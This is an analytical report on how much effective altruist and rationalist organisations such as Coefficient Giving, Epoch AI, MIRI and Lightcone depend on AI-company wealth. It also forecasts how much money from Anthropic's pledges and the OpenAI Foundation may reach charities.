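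How soon charities would benefit also depends on the kind of nonprofit that holds the shares. A private foundation must normally pay out about 5% of its investment assets each year. Good Ventures Foundation, for example, had to pay out at least $197 million in the year to June 2023, and it paid $338 million. Holding $10 billion of Anthropic shares would add about $500 million a year to a private foundation's required payout, and that amount would rise and fall with the share price. Many other nonprofits face no such minimum and could hold the shares for decades.

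The stake could also be affecting grants before anyone sells a share, because donors who expect AI money later can give away their Facebook money faster. Tuna told Stanford PACS that she and Moskovitz were approaching "a spend-down rate", meaning that they would use up their capital instead of giving away only its returns. Berger's letter described Good Ventures as eager to speed up its giving. Coefficient Giving said it made its larger commitment to GiveWell's charities partly because it expects large increases in philanthropic funding for such work.

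### How concentrated each field is

Of effective altruism's causes, global health depends least on one funder. Coefficient Giving supplied 16% of the money GiveWell raised in the year to January 2026. If GiveWell's other donors give the same $516 million as before, Coefficient Giving's $1 billion commitment will temporarily raise its share to about two thirds. But governments and much larger foundations are also active in global health. Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving's total spending in 2025 was about 10% of the Gates Foundation's. OECD's *Development Co‑operation Profiles*, which uses verified figures, puts Good Ventures' development funding at $203.4 million in 2024. That is a large sum for malaria charities but a small part of what the world spends on health in poor countries.

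The evidence is too thin to estimate what percentage of the movement's animal welfare funding comes from AI wealth. Moore's estimate implies that the movement spent about $200 million on animals in 2025, and Berger calls Coefficient Giving one of the big funders of work on farmed animals. In the year to June 2023, Good Ventures Foundation paid $3.5 million to Compassion in World Farming, a British campaign group, and $1.5 million to Anima, a Danish one, to press companies to treat chickens better. Some of these groups could be as dependent on Good Ventures as any AI safety organisation is. But AI companies have little reason to object to their work, so the main risk of relying on AI wealth is that their budgets would shrink if share prices fell, much more than that they would feel less free to speak.

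Funding for AI safety is far more concentrated. The best public guess is that Coefficient Giving spent $400 million on it in 2025, more than six times as much as the next largest funder. Moore estimated that the movement spent about $600 million that year on all global catastrophic risks, including pandemics. AI safety can't have received more than that, so Coefficient Giving supplied at least two thirds of its funding. Both figures are rough, and the true share could be lower if Moore's total left out some of the grants counted in the $400 million.

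Coefficient Giving's influence is growing fast in technical AI safety research, which tries to make AI systems safe by studying and changing them. It more than tripled its funding for this work, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. A researcher who entered the field in 2025 had a good chance of working on a project it funded.

Funding for movement infrastructure is harder to measure because the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours were both part of Effective Ventures for years. In the year to June 2023, Good Ventures paid about $49 million to Effective Ventures and the Centre for Effective Altruism, which was 15% of the total grants it paid that year. About $11 million went to funds that make their own grants, and more than $12 million went on leases and offices. Good Ventures Foundation labelled only $1.2 million for 80,000 Hours,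 but it also gave Effective Ventures $11.4 million in general support without saying which projects would use it.

These payments show that Good Ventures was funding conferences, offices, grant funds and career advice in the year FTX collapsed, but not what share of either organisation's budget it provided. Berger confirmed to Smith in 2026 that "we do fund a lot of the EA infrastructure".

Coefficient Giving is also expanding this work, and says its fund for effective giving and careers has nearly three times as much to spend in 2026 as in 2025. It reported on the Effective Altruism Forum that the organisations this fund supports moved about $300 million to charities in 2025. Some donors who give through these organisations therefore rely on a service that Coefficient Giving helps pay for, even though none of their own money comes from Good Ventures.

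### Epoch AI's donors

Epoch AI's dependence is easier to check because its *Funders* lists every donation of $70,000 or more, with donors' names, dates and amounts. Coefficient Giving made nine of these donations between June 2022 and October 2026, totaling $47.8 million. All the other donations with a stated amount total $2.2 million, so Coefficient Giving supplied about 96% of the listed money.

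In October 2026 Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $22.7 million, nearly half of everything it has ever given the group, but its share of donations to Epoch AI would still be 93% without any of the October donations. Its share was lower in 2025, at 86%, when Jaan Tallinn gave $600,000 and four other donors gave a total of $785,000.

The list covers only donations. Epoch AI also earns money from contracts, and its clients have included Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and the investment firm Bridgewater. It does not publish the value of most of these contracts, but it says that most of its funding comes from grants and donations. Coefficient Giving therefore probably supplies at least about half of Epoch AI's income, and perhaps far more.

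That money would be very hard to replace. The next largest source on the list, Tallinn and his Survival and Flourishing Fund, has given $1.2 million in total, and Epoch AI would need almost 20 times that to replace the October grant. Its other obvious option would be more contract work, some of it for the AI companies it studies. Losing an independent donor could therefore make it more dependent on those companies.

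How much of Epoch AI's funding comes from AI wealth depends on the source of Coefficient Giving's grants. Tallinn is an investor in Anthropic, but his money and the fund's make up only 2.5% of the listed donations. If Coefficient Giving's grants came from selling Facebook shares, AI wealth has funded very little of Epoch AI's work. But if the couple's Anthropic shares fund the next large grant, AI wealth could supply nearly all donations to Epoch AI within a year, even if the donors stay the same.

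Epoch AI also puts part of its own savings into AI and semiconductor shares, because it expects them to gain most when AI advances quickly, which is when its work matters most. TNW, by contrast, argued that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", and that a crash in those valuations would cut the budget for this work just as the need for it grew.

Which of them is right depends on why prices fall. If AI progress stalls, its dangers should grow more slowly, and the groups that monitor it could manage with less money. But AI shares could also crash because of a serious accident, or because cheap rival models wiped out the leading companies' profits while the technology kept improving. In either case, Epoch AI would have more work to do, and its savings and contract income could shrink at the same time. Its grants might shrink too if the money behind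 them was still in Anthropic shares.

### Counting Meta as an AI company

AI wealth's share of the whole movement's funding depends heavily on whether Facebook money counts as AI wealth. If it doesn't, there is little sign that AI equity paid for more than a small part of the roughly $2 billion that effective altruists moved in 2025. Even if all $200 million from Coefficient Giving's outside donors came from AI equity, it would be only a tenth of that total. If Facebook money does count, AI wealth supplied at least four fifths of Coefficient Giving's grants and about 40% of the movement's money.

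The larger figure reflects where the fortune began, which is a poor guide to dependence today. Good Ventures listed no Meta shares in June 2023 and had apparently just sold a very large block of them. At the time, Meta was losing money on virtual reality and was not yet a serious contender in AI. A malaria charity or AI safety group that received cash from that sale would lose none of it if Meta's AI business failed, though such a failure could affect future gifts from any Meta shares the couple still own.

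## Who pays for the rationalist organisations?

The rationalist organisations' two largest named donors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, both invested in Anthropic's first funding round. They supplied about 70% of the money MIRI raised from December 2025 to early 2026. Neither has said whether those gifts came from Anthropic shares, and Tallinn has often given cryptocurrency.

### MIRI's donors

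MIRI has relied on a series of rich donors. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was an important early donor. Open Philanthropy then gave about $14.8 million between 2016 and 2020, according to Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) — Total Funding Raised*. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, donated ether, and Longterm Wiki puts MIRI's income that year at $25.6 million, its highest annual income. MIRI spent $6.5 million in 2024 (Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — Annual Cash Burn*), and MIRI (2024) reported just over two years of reserves.

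In December 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. According to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), about 350 people gave $1.8 million, nearly a third of it on the last day of the year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) matched $1.6 million of that, which brought the total to 57% of the target. MIRI thought a weak cryptocurrency market might have reduced donations, because donors with crypto wealth had given generously in boom years.

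Two much larger gifts followed in early 2026:

| Source | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz | $10.0 million | 61% |
| One anonymous donor | $2.9 million | 18% |
| About 350 fundraiser donors | $1.8 million | 11% |
| SFF (Jaan Tallinn) | $1.6 million | 10% |

MIRI said the fundraiser and these gifts had roughly tripled its reserves. Moskovitz's gift alone would cover about 18 months of spending at the 2024 rate, so MIRI could survive for some time if he never gave again. But the fundraiser donors gave the equivalent of only 28% of its 2024 spending, so without a few rich donors MIRI would eventually have to become much smaller.

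### How Tallinn's fund makes its grants

Tallinn was the only funder of SFF's 2025 round, and twelve recommenders advised him on how to spend the money. Their estimates of how much good the money would do allowed for diminishing returns on larger grants.

Suppose a recommender thinks a forum is the best use of the first $200,000, but a research group would make better use of anything beyond that. The recommender's share goes to the forum until it has $200,000, and then to the research group. Tallinn makes similar estimates about the recommenders, deciding how much to entrust to one before another would spend the next dollar better. Software simulates the grants that would result if the recommenders took turns allocating money. The recommenders then discuss their disagreements and revise their estimates, and Tallinn can adjust the final amounts.

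The process favours applicants that one recommender is excited about over those that everyone mildly likes, as MIRI's 2025 recommendation shows. The Survival and Flourishing Fund divided its recommenders into a main group and two smaller ones, focused on fairness and freedom. The freedom group recommended $1.56 million for MIRI and the main group only $46,000. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, and its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, were both in the main group, so the grant doesn't look like self-dealing.

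Recommended grants in the round totalled $34.3 million, well above the $10 million to $20 million that SFF had expected. About 86% went to work on AI, and roughly half of the rest to biosecurity. About $9.7 million was conditional on recipients raising money from others. SFF said it set this condition to make recipients more independent and to encourage new donors.

Outsiders don't know how much of this money came from cryptocurrency and how much from Anthropic shares. Fortune reported that Tallinn gave the London company Faculty AI 350 ether in 2018 and 50 bitcoin in 2020, together worth about $750,000 at the time. His pledge to donate in line with the price of ether ended with his 2024 gifts. Cryptocurrency seems the more likely source of most of his giving up to 2025, because Anthropic was a private company then and its shares were much harder to sell than ether.

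Tallinn's future giving may be different. Longterm Wiki's *Jaan Tallinn* page gives a very rough estimate of his wealth, at $3 billion to $10 billion or more, including $2 billion to $6 billion or more in Anthropic shares. If those figures are anywhere near right, AI equity is now the larger part of his wealth, whatever he sold to pay for the 2025 grants.

### Why Good Ventures withdrew

Good Ventures announced in 2024 that it would stop funding a few causes, which together made up less than 5% of its yearly grants. It said the decision was not a judgment on the value of the grantees' work.

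Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, was among the organisations affected. Pollock's *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us about the effective altruism community's ecosystem and funding* quotes Lightcone's chief executive, Oliver Habryka, as writing that Open Philanthropy could no longer use Good Ventures' money for projects involving almost any "rationality community building". This applied even if such work was only a fraction of what an organisation did.

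Habryka thought the reason was Moskovitz's reputation. In *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, a podcast episode co-hosted by Elizabeth Van Nostrand, he argued that Moskovitz had become more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. After that, Habryka said, a project had to be *obviously* low-risk, because Open Philanthropy's staff did not talk to Good Ventures enough to argue for exceptions. The hosts warned listeners that the episode was pretty one-sided.

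Moskovitz gave a different explanation in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote that he cared about what he was responsible for, while everyone else had framed the argument as one about reputation. He no longer wanted to see somebody he loathed get a platform "only to discover I paid for the platform". He blamed the rationalists' "decoupling norms", the habit of judging an idea apart from its context and who holds it, for making room for things he did not want to support.

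He also wrote that each additional cause took his time and energy, and that he would rather have someone who felt strongly about it take over. He argued that his apparent power over Open Philanthropy came from its lack of other donors. He hoped new donors would make it more independent, and said he would even be happy to leave its board. He accepted that his decisions had had an unintended chilling effect on people there.

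The two accounts overlap, since a donor who feels responsible for what he funds will turn down many of the same grants as one who worries about being blamed for it. The decision to withdraw does not seem to have come from the staff who assessed Lightcone. Eli Rose, one of those staff, wrote that LessWrong had been strongly positive for AI safety, and that Good Ventures withdrew before Open Philanthropy had decided whether to keep funding Lightcone.

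Neither man suggested that the withdrawal had anything to do with protecting an AI company. Moskovitz's later $10 million gift to MIRI makes that unlikely, since MIRI (2025) describes its recent work as raising the alarm about the race to superintelligent AI. But the episode shows how much a rationalist organisation can lose when one donor changes his mind for reasons unrelated to the quality of its work.

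### How Lightcone replaced the money

Open Philanthropy gave Lightcone $4.5 million in September 2022, according to Longterm Wiki. Its next two grants, in 2023, came to $2.96 million over two years. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure — General Support (2023)* describes $370,000 of this as an "exit grant" for work other than LessWrong and new projects. Open Philanthropy was therefore already pulling back before Good Ventures' announcement. In December 2025, Habryka wrote in an appeal for Lightcone Infrastructure that Coefficient Giving still appeared to have "some kind of blacklist" against recommending grants to it.

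Lightcone also owns Lighthaven, a campus in Berkeley that it rents out for conferences and training programmes. In 2025 Lighthaven cost $3.6 million, including $1 million in mortgage interest, and earned $3.2 million. LessWrong and the other projects cost another $1.7 million, and Lightcone also had to pay $1 million in interest deferred from 2024. Donations covered the resulting $3.1 million gap almost exactly.

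Most of the replacement money came from individuals. Lightcone's previous fundraiser had raised just over $2 million of its $3 million target, and grants from SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund in mid-2025 helped it make the late interest payment. Pollock said that even in difficult times Lightcone could get large donations from people in technology and cryptocurrency.

The bankruptcy of FTX, a past donor, left Lightcone more dependent on Tallinn. Court filings by FTX's estate listed several payments in 2022 to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which was then Lightcone's legal home. Tallinn and the company that runs SFF's process provided $1.7 million to help Lightcone settle with the estate. They treated it as an advance on future grants, so Tallinn pays only half of what SFF recommends for Lightcone until the amount withheld reaches $1.29 million. For the December 2025 fundraiser,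 SFF therefore offered 12.5 cents for each dollar that Lightcone raised, instead of 25.

Lightcone helped build the software SFF uses to choose grants, but SFF is strict about conflicts of interest. Habryka says about half of SFF's recommenders have had to stand aside from decisions on Lightcone. Many of them are friends of Lightcone's staff.

In its December 2025 appeal, Lightcone asked for $3 million. It had less than a month of funding in the bank, and Habryka expected to shut Lightcone down and sell Lighthaven if it raised less than $1.4 million. Lightcone was still starting new projects in the summer of 2026, so it presumably found at least that much.

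### The Center for Applied Rationality

CFAR is harder to assess. It reported receiving $150,000 from SFF and $166,000 from a private donor in 2025. Its latest fundraiser fell short of its goal, but the donations helped pay for a workshop in January 2026 and the planning of another for September. These pilot workshops have about 25 paying participants each, and CFAR also earns money by renting out a venue in Bodega Bay, north of San Francisco.

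Impala's *Center for Applied Rationality*, a profile from a company that sells data on charities, puts CFAR's 2024 budget at about $10.1 million. That is a poor guide to what its workshops cost, because CFAR's accounts included Lightcone until Lightcone Infrastructure became a separate charity. (The profile also lists CFAR's causes as public health, science and medical research, which does not inspire confidence.)

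Impala lists the American Online Giving Foundation and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation among CFAR's donors in 2025. Both pass on other people's gifts, so their names don't show who originally gave the money. Outsiders would have no way to tell if an Anthropic employee gave to CFAR through either of them.

### Habryka's new fund

In 2026 Habryka launched a platform through which several donors can make grants together. Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) gives a tentative list of funders for the first round:

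- $10 million from Tallinn, if other funders put in $10 million
- about $5 million from Moskovitz, who might give $10 million over the first year if the round went well
- at least $5 million from two anonymous donors
- about $2 million each from the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, the second of which is a Lightcone programme
- about $300,000 from two other named people

If everyone gave these amounts, the total would be about $24 million, and 62% of it would come from Tallinn and Moskovitz. Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, and planned to announce recommendations by 23 October.

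Lightcone Commons works much like SFF, but donors split the cost of projects they both like in proportion to their budgets. If Tallinn has $10 million to give and Moskovitz $5 million, and both want a project to get $150,000, Tallinn pays $100,000 and Moskovitz $50,000. Each donor can refuse to fund a project but can't veto another's grant, which partly deals with Moskovitz's earlier complaint.

The platform could also change who pays for Lightcone. It charges donors a 3% fee on top of their grants, plus 2% for the evaluators who recommend the grants. A $20 million round would bring Lightcone $600,000. Four such rounds a year would bring in $2.4 million, more than the $2 million in donations Lightcone said it needed to keep going as before in 2026, though the platform will have costs and the largest donors pay lower fees. Lightcone might no longer have to worry every December about closing,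 but it would then rely on fees from a few very rich people, two of whom are early investors in Anthropic.

### Exposure to AI wealth

There is little direct evidence of gifts from AI company staff. Lightcone said its previous fundraiser had brought in "a bunch of private company equity", which it expected to sell, but did not name the company. Its list of people who had donated or strongly recommended donating includes Richard Ngo, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, all former OpenAI employees. MIRI named 18 of the roughly 50 people who gave it about $5,000 or more, but did not say where they worked.

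Lightcone expects more of this money. It runs a business incubator with Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, and the two told applicants that "vast torrents of philanthropic funding" would come from Anthropic employees and the OpenAI Foundation (Manifund and Lightcone Infrastructure, 2026). Habryka is less sure that Lightcone should distribute it. He wrote that Lightcone's relatively adversarial stance toward the AI companies made it "not a great fit" for the job, but that he saw nobody else who would do it well.

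On present evidence, the rationalist organisations are more exposed to AI wealth than effective altruism as a whole, which has a large base of global health donors that they can't match. MIRI is the clearest example. Lightcone looks safer because it earns so much from Lighthaven, but some of Lighthaven's customers also depend on grants. In 2025, SFF recommended $289,000 for one of them, MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. MATS supplied about $1.2 million of Lighthaven's revenue before it decided to move its summer programme elsewhere.

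The comparison with effective altruism's own AI safety groups is much less certain. Many of those groups rely on Coefficient Giving, and so on Moskovitz and Tuna, while the rationalists rely more on Tallinn, whose wealth may be even more concentrated in Anthropic. The comparison also depends on the identity of the anonymous donors who gave MIRI $2.9 million and tentatively offered Lightcone Commons at least $5 million. If they work at AI companies, nearly all of the largest recent gifts to the rationalist organisations came from people with a financial stake in AI.

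## How much AI money has been promised, and how much is likely to arrive?

Anthropic, its founders and its staff had promised shares to good causes that were worth about $250 billion at the company's listing price. The OpenAI Foundation held another $167 billion at the end of 2025. Very little of this has reached working charities, and the founders' pledge, the largest of Anthropic's promises, is not legally binding. On plausible assumptions, effective altruist causes might get between $0.5 billion and $5 billion a year from Anthropic's founders and staff, compared with the roughly $2 billion that the whole movement directed in 2025.

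### Who has promised what

A few days after the listing, Canelakes (2026) reported the size and terms of Anthropic's promises in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. The table values the promises at the listing price of $83 a share. Its staff and match figures are scaled down from an estimate by the news site TechCrunch, which used a price of about $95.

| Pool | Value | Legally committed to charity? | Who chooses the recipients | Link to effective altruism |
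|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | $112 billion | No | Each founder | Personal ties of some founders |
| Staff pledges | $20 billion | Only once shares are in a donor-advised fund | Each employee | Some staff |
| Company match | $46 billion | Probably, once staff donate | Probably each employee | Some staff |
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | No outside charity owns it | Anthropic | None announced |
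| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion | Yes, a nonprofit owns it | The foundation | None announced |

The four Anthropic pools total about 3 billion shares, or 18% of the company before the listing. Anthropic's own figure is roughly 20%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026), so TechCrunch may have slightly underestimated what the staff have pledged.

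### The founders' pledge

In an essay in January 2026, Dario Amodei set out the pledge by Anthropic's seven founders to give away 80% of their wealth. Forbes then estimated that each founder was worth $3.7 billion, as reported by Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*, which made the pledge worth about $21 billion. By October it was worth $79 billion, according to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, and at the listing price it was worth $112 billion. The increase came from the rising value of the founders' shares, since the pledge stayed at 80%.

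Anthropic told investors that the pledges are "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. A founder could therefore give less, or nothing, without breaking any law. The founders have not decided when they will give, how much at a time, or to whom. They could fulfil the pledges through their own foundations or donor-advised funds.

Anthropic's voting structure makes the pledge easier to keep. Founders of technology companies often keep their shares in order to keep their votes. Anthropic's founders vote through a separate company, which holds a single special share with 50.1% of the voting power on most matters. Sataua reported that a founder can stay in that company with only 2% of the ordinary shares they held at the listing. A founder could therefore give away 98% of those shares and still help run Anthropic. A charity funded by a founder may then have a donor who has little left to gain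 from the share price but still has power over the company.

The founders have ties to effective altruism, such as Daniela Amodei's marriage to Holden Karnofsky, but these vary in strength. Dario Amodei presented the pledge mainly as a response to extreme concentrations of wealth, which are not one of the movement's usual causes. Pollard reported that the US Treasury secretary had said at least one founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children.

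### Staff shares and the company match

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its equity donation programme. The company employs 5,300 people, so if TechCrunch's estimate of $23 billion in pledges is right, each participant has pledged nearly $9 million on average. The company adds three shares for every share that longer-serving staff pledge, and one for every share that newer staff pledge.

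Charity would therefore receive $20 million if an early employee gave away $5 million of a $10 million holding, and $10 million if a newer employee gave the same amount. TechCrunch put the total match at $53 billion, or $2.30 for each dollar pledged, which implies that about two thirds of the pledged stock, by value, qualifies for the higher rate. So much of the money comes from people who joined Anthropic early, when it was a small company with close ties to effective altruism.

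The company pays the match in Class N shares. These have no votes, but according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), they generally turn into ordinary voting shares when the holder sells them to an outsider. A charity can therefore sell them much as it would any other shares. Each new share leaves the other shareholders with a slightly smaller part of the company. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that Anthropic had already shown prospective investors a non-cash expense for this giving.

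This money is more certain than the founders' pledge, because gifts to donor-advised funds are irrevocable. But TechCrunch's $23 billion figure may include shares that staff have promised but not yet transferred. If an employee backed out before donating, charities would lose up to four times the value of the shares, because they would also lose the matching donation.

### The Public Benefit Fund

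Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund in October 2026 and has put 846.8 million shares into it, or 5% of the company. The board may add another 2% each time Anthropic's value rises 50% above a set baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the listing price. If so, the board could first add shares at a share price of about $124.50.

Anthropic's board ultimately controls the fund, and the company still owns the shares through a subsidiary. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic said it chose a wholly owned company over a charity so that it could switch between different forms of giving. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, can appoint a majority of the board. Anthropic has promised not to use the shares for lobbying or political donations, but it has not said who will run the fund or when it will start giving.

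The fund's stated ideas are large donations to traditional nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups, such as workers who lose out because of AI. Effective altruist charities could be included under either idea, but they have no special claim to the money, so it would be a mistake for now to count the fund as money for the movement.

Anthropic's other gifts are much smaller. It has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, $150 million to a fellowship that places people at nonprofits, and $50 million to a donor-advised fund for Bay Area charities. That fund's first $500,000 went to a food bank, a homeless shelter and similar local causes.

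### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is the largest charity in the United States by assets. At the end of 2025, it held $140.2 billion of equity in OpenAI's business and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares. These figures come from a New York Times report on the foundation's first tax filing since OpenAI's restructuring, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

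The foundation has given away very little of this so far. It granted $41 million in 2025, about 0.02% of its year-end assets, though it received its stake only that October. It has since approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). That $1 billion is 0.6% of its assets at the end of 2025.

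Little of the money is likely to go through effective altruist grantmakers. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving said in July that the foundation "will not defer to us and can speak for itself". The foundation may still become a major funder of AI safety, a cause it shares with the movement.

### When the money can move

Anthropic arranged a share sale for staff in February 2026, then sold 980 million shares to the public that November at $83 each. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, closed that day at $97.17, and were at $87.64 two trading days later.

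The listing gave the shares a public price, but most insiders can't sell yet. The lock-up on most holders lasts up to 180 days from 18 November, or until 17 May 2027 at the latest, and for many staff it covers gifts as well as sales. It could end sooner, after Anthropic reports its results for the first quarter of 2027. The founders' lock-up lasts up to 365 days, though some of their shares may be released after about 180.

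So charities are unlikely to receive much from staff before the middle of 2027, or from founders before 2028. The founders have pledged about 1.35 billion shares, more than Anthropic sold in its listing, which was the largest on record, and the other Anthropic pools hold about 1.65 billion more. Selling all of these within a few months would probably push down the price, so charities would have to spread the sales over years. They are therefore likely to raise somewhat less than the paper value of the pledges.

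### Three views of the yearly flow

Most public discussion of these sums goes back to *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026). Nan Ransohoff, who leads work on public goods at the payments company Stripe, added up the OpenAI Foundation's stake, then worth about $220 billion, and the Anthropic shares held by its founders and staff. The Next Web reported that the total was roughly $370 billion, and that paying out 10% of it a year would give $37 billion annually. Ransohoff treated the $37 billion as the low end of a range up to $100 billion.

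The essay appeared in May, before Anthropic announced the Public Benefit Fund and before the listing. Applying its method to the five pools in the table would give about $41 billion a year. The assets have changed less than one might expect, partly because the table uses the foundation's lower valuation from the end of 2025. The 10% is the weaker part of the estimate.

Berger discussed the essay with Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, at an event that the magazine Asterisk held in July. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Berger accepted the rough size of the estimate, put the assets at perhaps $400 billion, and called a 10% payout "not a crazy assumption". But he had three reservations:

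- Both the assets and the payout are highly uncertain, because they depend on the value of two potentially volatile companies. The early years are especially hard to predict.
- The change is mostly one of scale. Total US giving would rise by less than 10%, and $40 billion is about what the United States cut from foreign aid in 2025. It is also about five times what the Gates Foundation spends.
- Ransohoff wrote from a Silicon Valley point of view. Berger thought the essay might understate how much AI philanthropy would change, while many other causes already had good organisations that new donors could support.

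Reich thought the estimate could be far too high. He said that in earlier waves of new wealth, rich people had given away only about 1% to 1.5% a year. At that rate, $370 billion would yield $3.7 billion to $5.6 billion a year, as little as a tenth of Ransohoff's lowest figure.

He mainly blamed donor-advised funds, which have no minimum payout and whose managers earn fees on whatever stays in the account. Anthropic's staff are mostly young and have demanding jobs, so many may put off deciding where to give their money.

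Berger was less worried, because he understood that donor-advised funds pay out around 20% of their assets a year. Fortune (2026) puts the figure at about a quarter. Reich answered that these are averages across all accounts. If two accounts are the same size, and one donor gives away 40% while the other gives away nothing, the average is 20%, but the second donor's money has done no good.

These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Reich's 1% to 1.5% is the share of their wealth that rich people give away, whereas Ransohoff's 10% applies to money already set aside for charity. Reich's rate therefore seems the better guide to the founders' pledge, since the founders still own the pledged shares and can keep them. It is probably too low for shares that staff have already put into donor-advised funds. The OpenAI Foundation has so far paid out at a lower rate than either.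 Berger expects it to become a private foundation eventually, and the usual 5% minimum would then require it to pay out more than $8 billion a year.

Reich also said the estimate could be too low, because people who believe AI will transform the world within ten years have little reason to save their money. If the newly rich at Anthropic act on what many of them say they believe, they should give much faster than Rockefeller or Carnegie did. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard something similar, though he added that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe".

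### How much AI safety could use

Spending the money well may be harder than raising it, depending on the cause. Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026) collects proposals for the new money, including an argument that donors could spend $50 billion a year effectively. Another is to develop and distribute new vaccines for diseases that affect the world's poorest people. AI safety is a much smaller field and can't grow as fast.

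*AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) models how much new money might reach AI safety. It starts with the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders, then allows for when they can sell shares, how much they pay out and how much they give to AI safety. In the main scenario, funding rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028 and then stays roughly flat until 2035.

The model also estimates that the field has enough capable people to spend only $0.92 billion responsibly in 2028. Unspent money would build up to about $20 billion by 2032, and AI safety organisations could not use the full yearly amount until 2033. If that is right, most of the money would make no difference to AI safety for several years, and a donor who gave half as much in 2028 would hardly affect what the field could do that year.

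The size of the jump depends on generous assumptions. In the model, founders give AI safety $3.68 billion a year, or 4.7% of their $78.3 billion pool. A founder who paid out 10% a year would have to give nearly half of that to AI safety. The model's figure for the field's 2025 funding is also low, at $220 million, when Coefficient Giving alone probably spent $400 million. A stricter definition of AI safety may explain the difference, but with the higher figure the jump would be 17-fold instead of 31-fold. Chuzeville calls the model a scenario, not a forecast, and it is most useful for showing that funding could grow much faster than the number of people who know how to spend it.

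### A worked forecast

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how much of the founders' pledge could reach effective altruist causes:

*yearly flow = pledged wealth × fraction honoured × yearly payout × share to effective altruist causes*

Only the $112 billion figure comes from a market price. The other numbers are assumptions. If the founders honour half of the pledge, pay out 10% of that money each year, and give 30% of the payout to causes that effective altruists favour, those causes would receive $1.7 billion a year. With a payout of 1.5%, they would receive $0.25 billion a year.

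| Yearly payout | Anthropic at $83 a share | Anthropic at $41.50 a share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.68 billion | $0.84 billion |
| 5% | $0.84 billion | $0.42 billion |
| 1.5% | $0.25 billion | $0.13 billion |

Coefficient Giving's regular grantmaking is about $1.2 billion a year. The highest figure in the table would more than double that, and the lowest would add about a tenth. Neither would replace Coefficient Giving's funding soon, because founders' money is unlikely to arrive in large amounts before 2028.

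The 30% share is the hardest of these assumptions to check. Berger expects new donors to defer to organisations like his "well under 50 percent" of the time, but donors could give to malaria charities or AI safety without consulting Coefficient Giving. If the true share is 10%, every figure in the table falls by two thirds.

Staff money could matter more than the founders' money, at least at first. The staff pledges and match are worth about $66 billion at the listing price. If staff honour 90% of this, pay out 20% a year (the average for donor-advised funds) and give 30% of that to effective altruist causes, those causes would get about $3.6 billion in the first year. That is twice the highest figure for the founders, from a much smaller pool. At that payout rate, with no investment growth, the accounts would be half empty after about three years. If staff paid out 1.5% instead, they would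 supply only about $0.27 billion in the first year.

The combined estimate for the founders and staff is about $0.5 billion to $5 billion a year. Anthropic would be the source of most effective altruist funding at the top of that range, but Moskovitz and Tuna would remain the main funders at the bottom.

### If share prices fall

A one-dollar change in Anthropic's share price changes the value of the founders' pledge by $1.35 billion, more than Coefficient Giving normally spends in a year. The price moved by more than $30 in its first three days of trading. Nobody was going to give the money that week, but charities that hire staff or sign leases because they expect it are relying on a price that can change a great deal before the money arrives.

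If the price halved to $41.50, the founders' pledge would be worth $56 billion, and the Anthropic pools together would fall from about $248 billion to $124 billion. The company's match would also lose value, because it is paid in shares. The founders could still keep their pledge. Each owns about $20 billion of stock on average at the listing price, so after a halving they could give away 80% and keep $2 billion each. Less wealthy staff who had not yet transferred their shares might be more tempted to give less.

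The OpenAI Foundation is a separate donor with a different company behind it, so it might offer some protection if Anthropic lost customers to OpenAI, because one pool of money could then grow while the other shrank. Company news can move one company's share price without moving the whole market. On 23 November, the Nasdaq index rose about 6% while Anthropic's shares fell 1.4%.

But the OpenAI Foundation would offer little protection against the loss of Anthropic donors if investors lost faith in AI generally. Both companies sell similar products, need enormous computing power and are valued on the expectation of rapid growth. Cheaper rival models, strict new laws or a long slump in demand would probably hurt both. If both companies lost half their value, the five pools would fall from about $415 billion to $208 billion, and a 10% payout would supply about $21 billion a year instead of $41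 billion. Good Ventures could also lose money at the same time if it still holds large stakes in chipmakers.

Once the lock-up ends, a donor-advised fund can sell its Anthropic shares without paying capital gains tax and buy other investments. That would be harder for the OpenAI Foundation, because its stake is huge and the company is private. Selling would also be awkward for Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, because investors might take large sales by the company's own fund as a bad sign.

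## How can donors influence a movement without giving orders?

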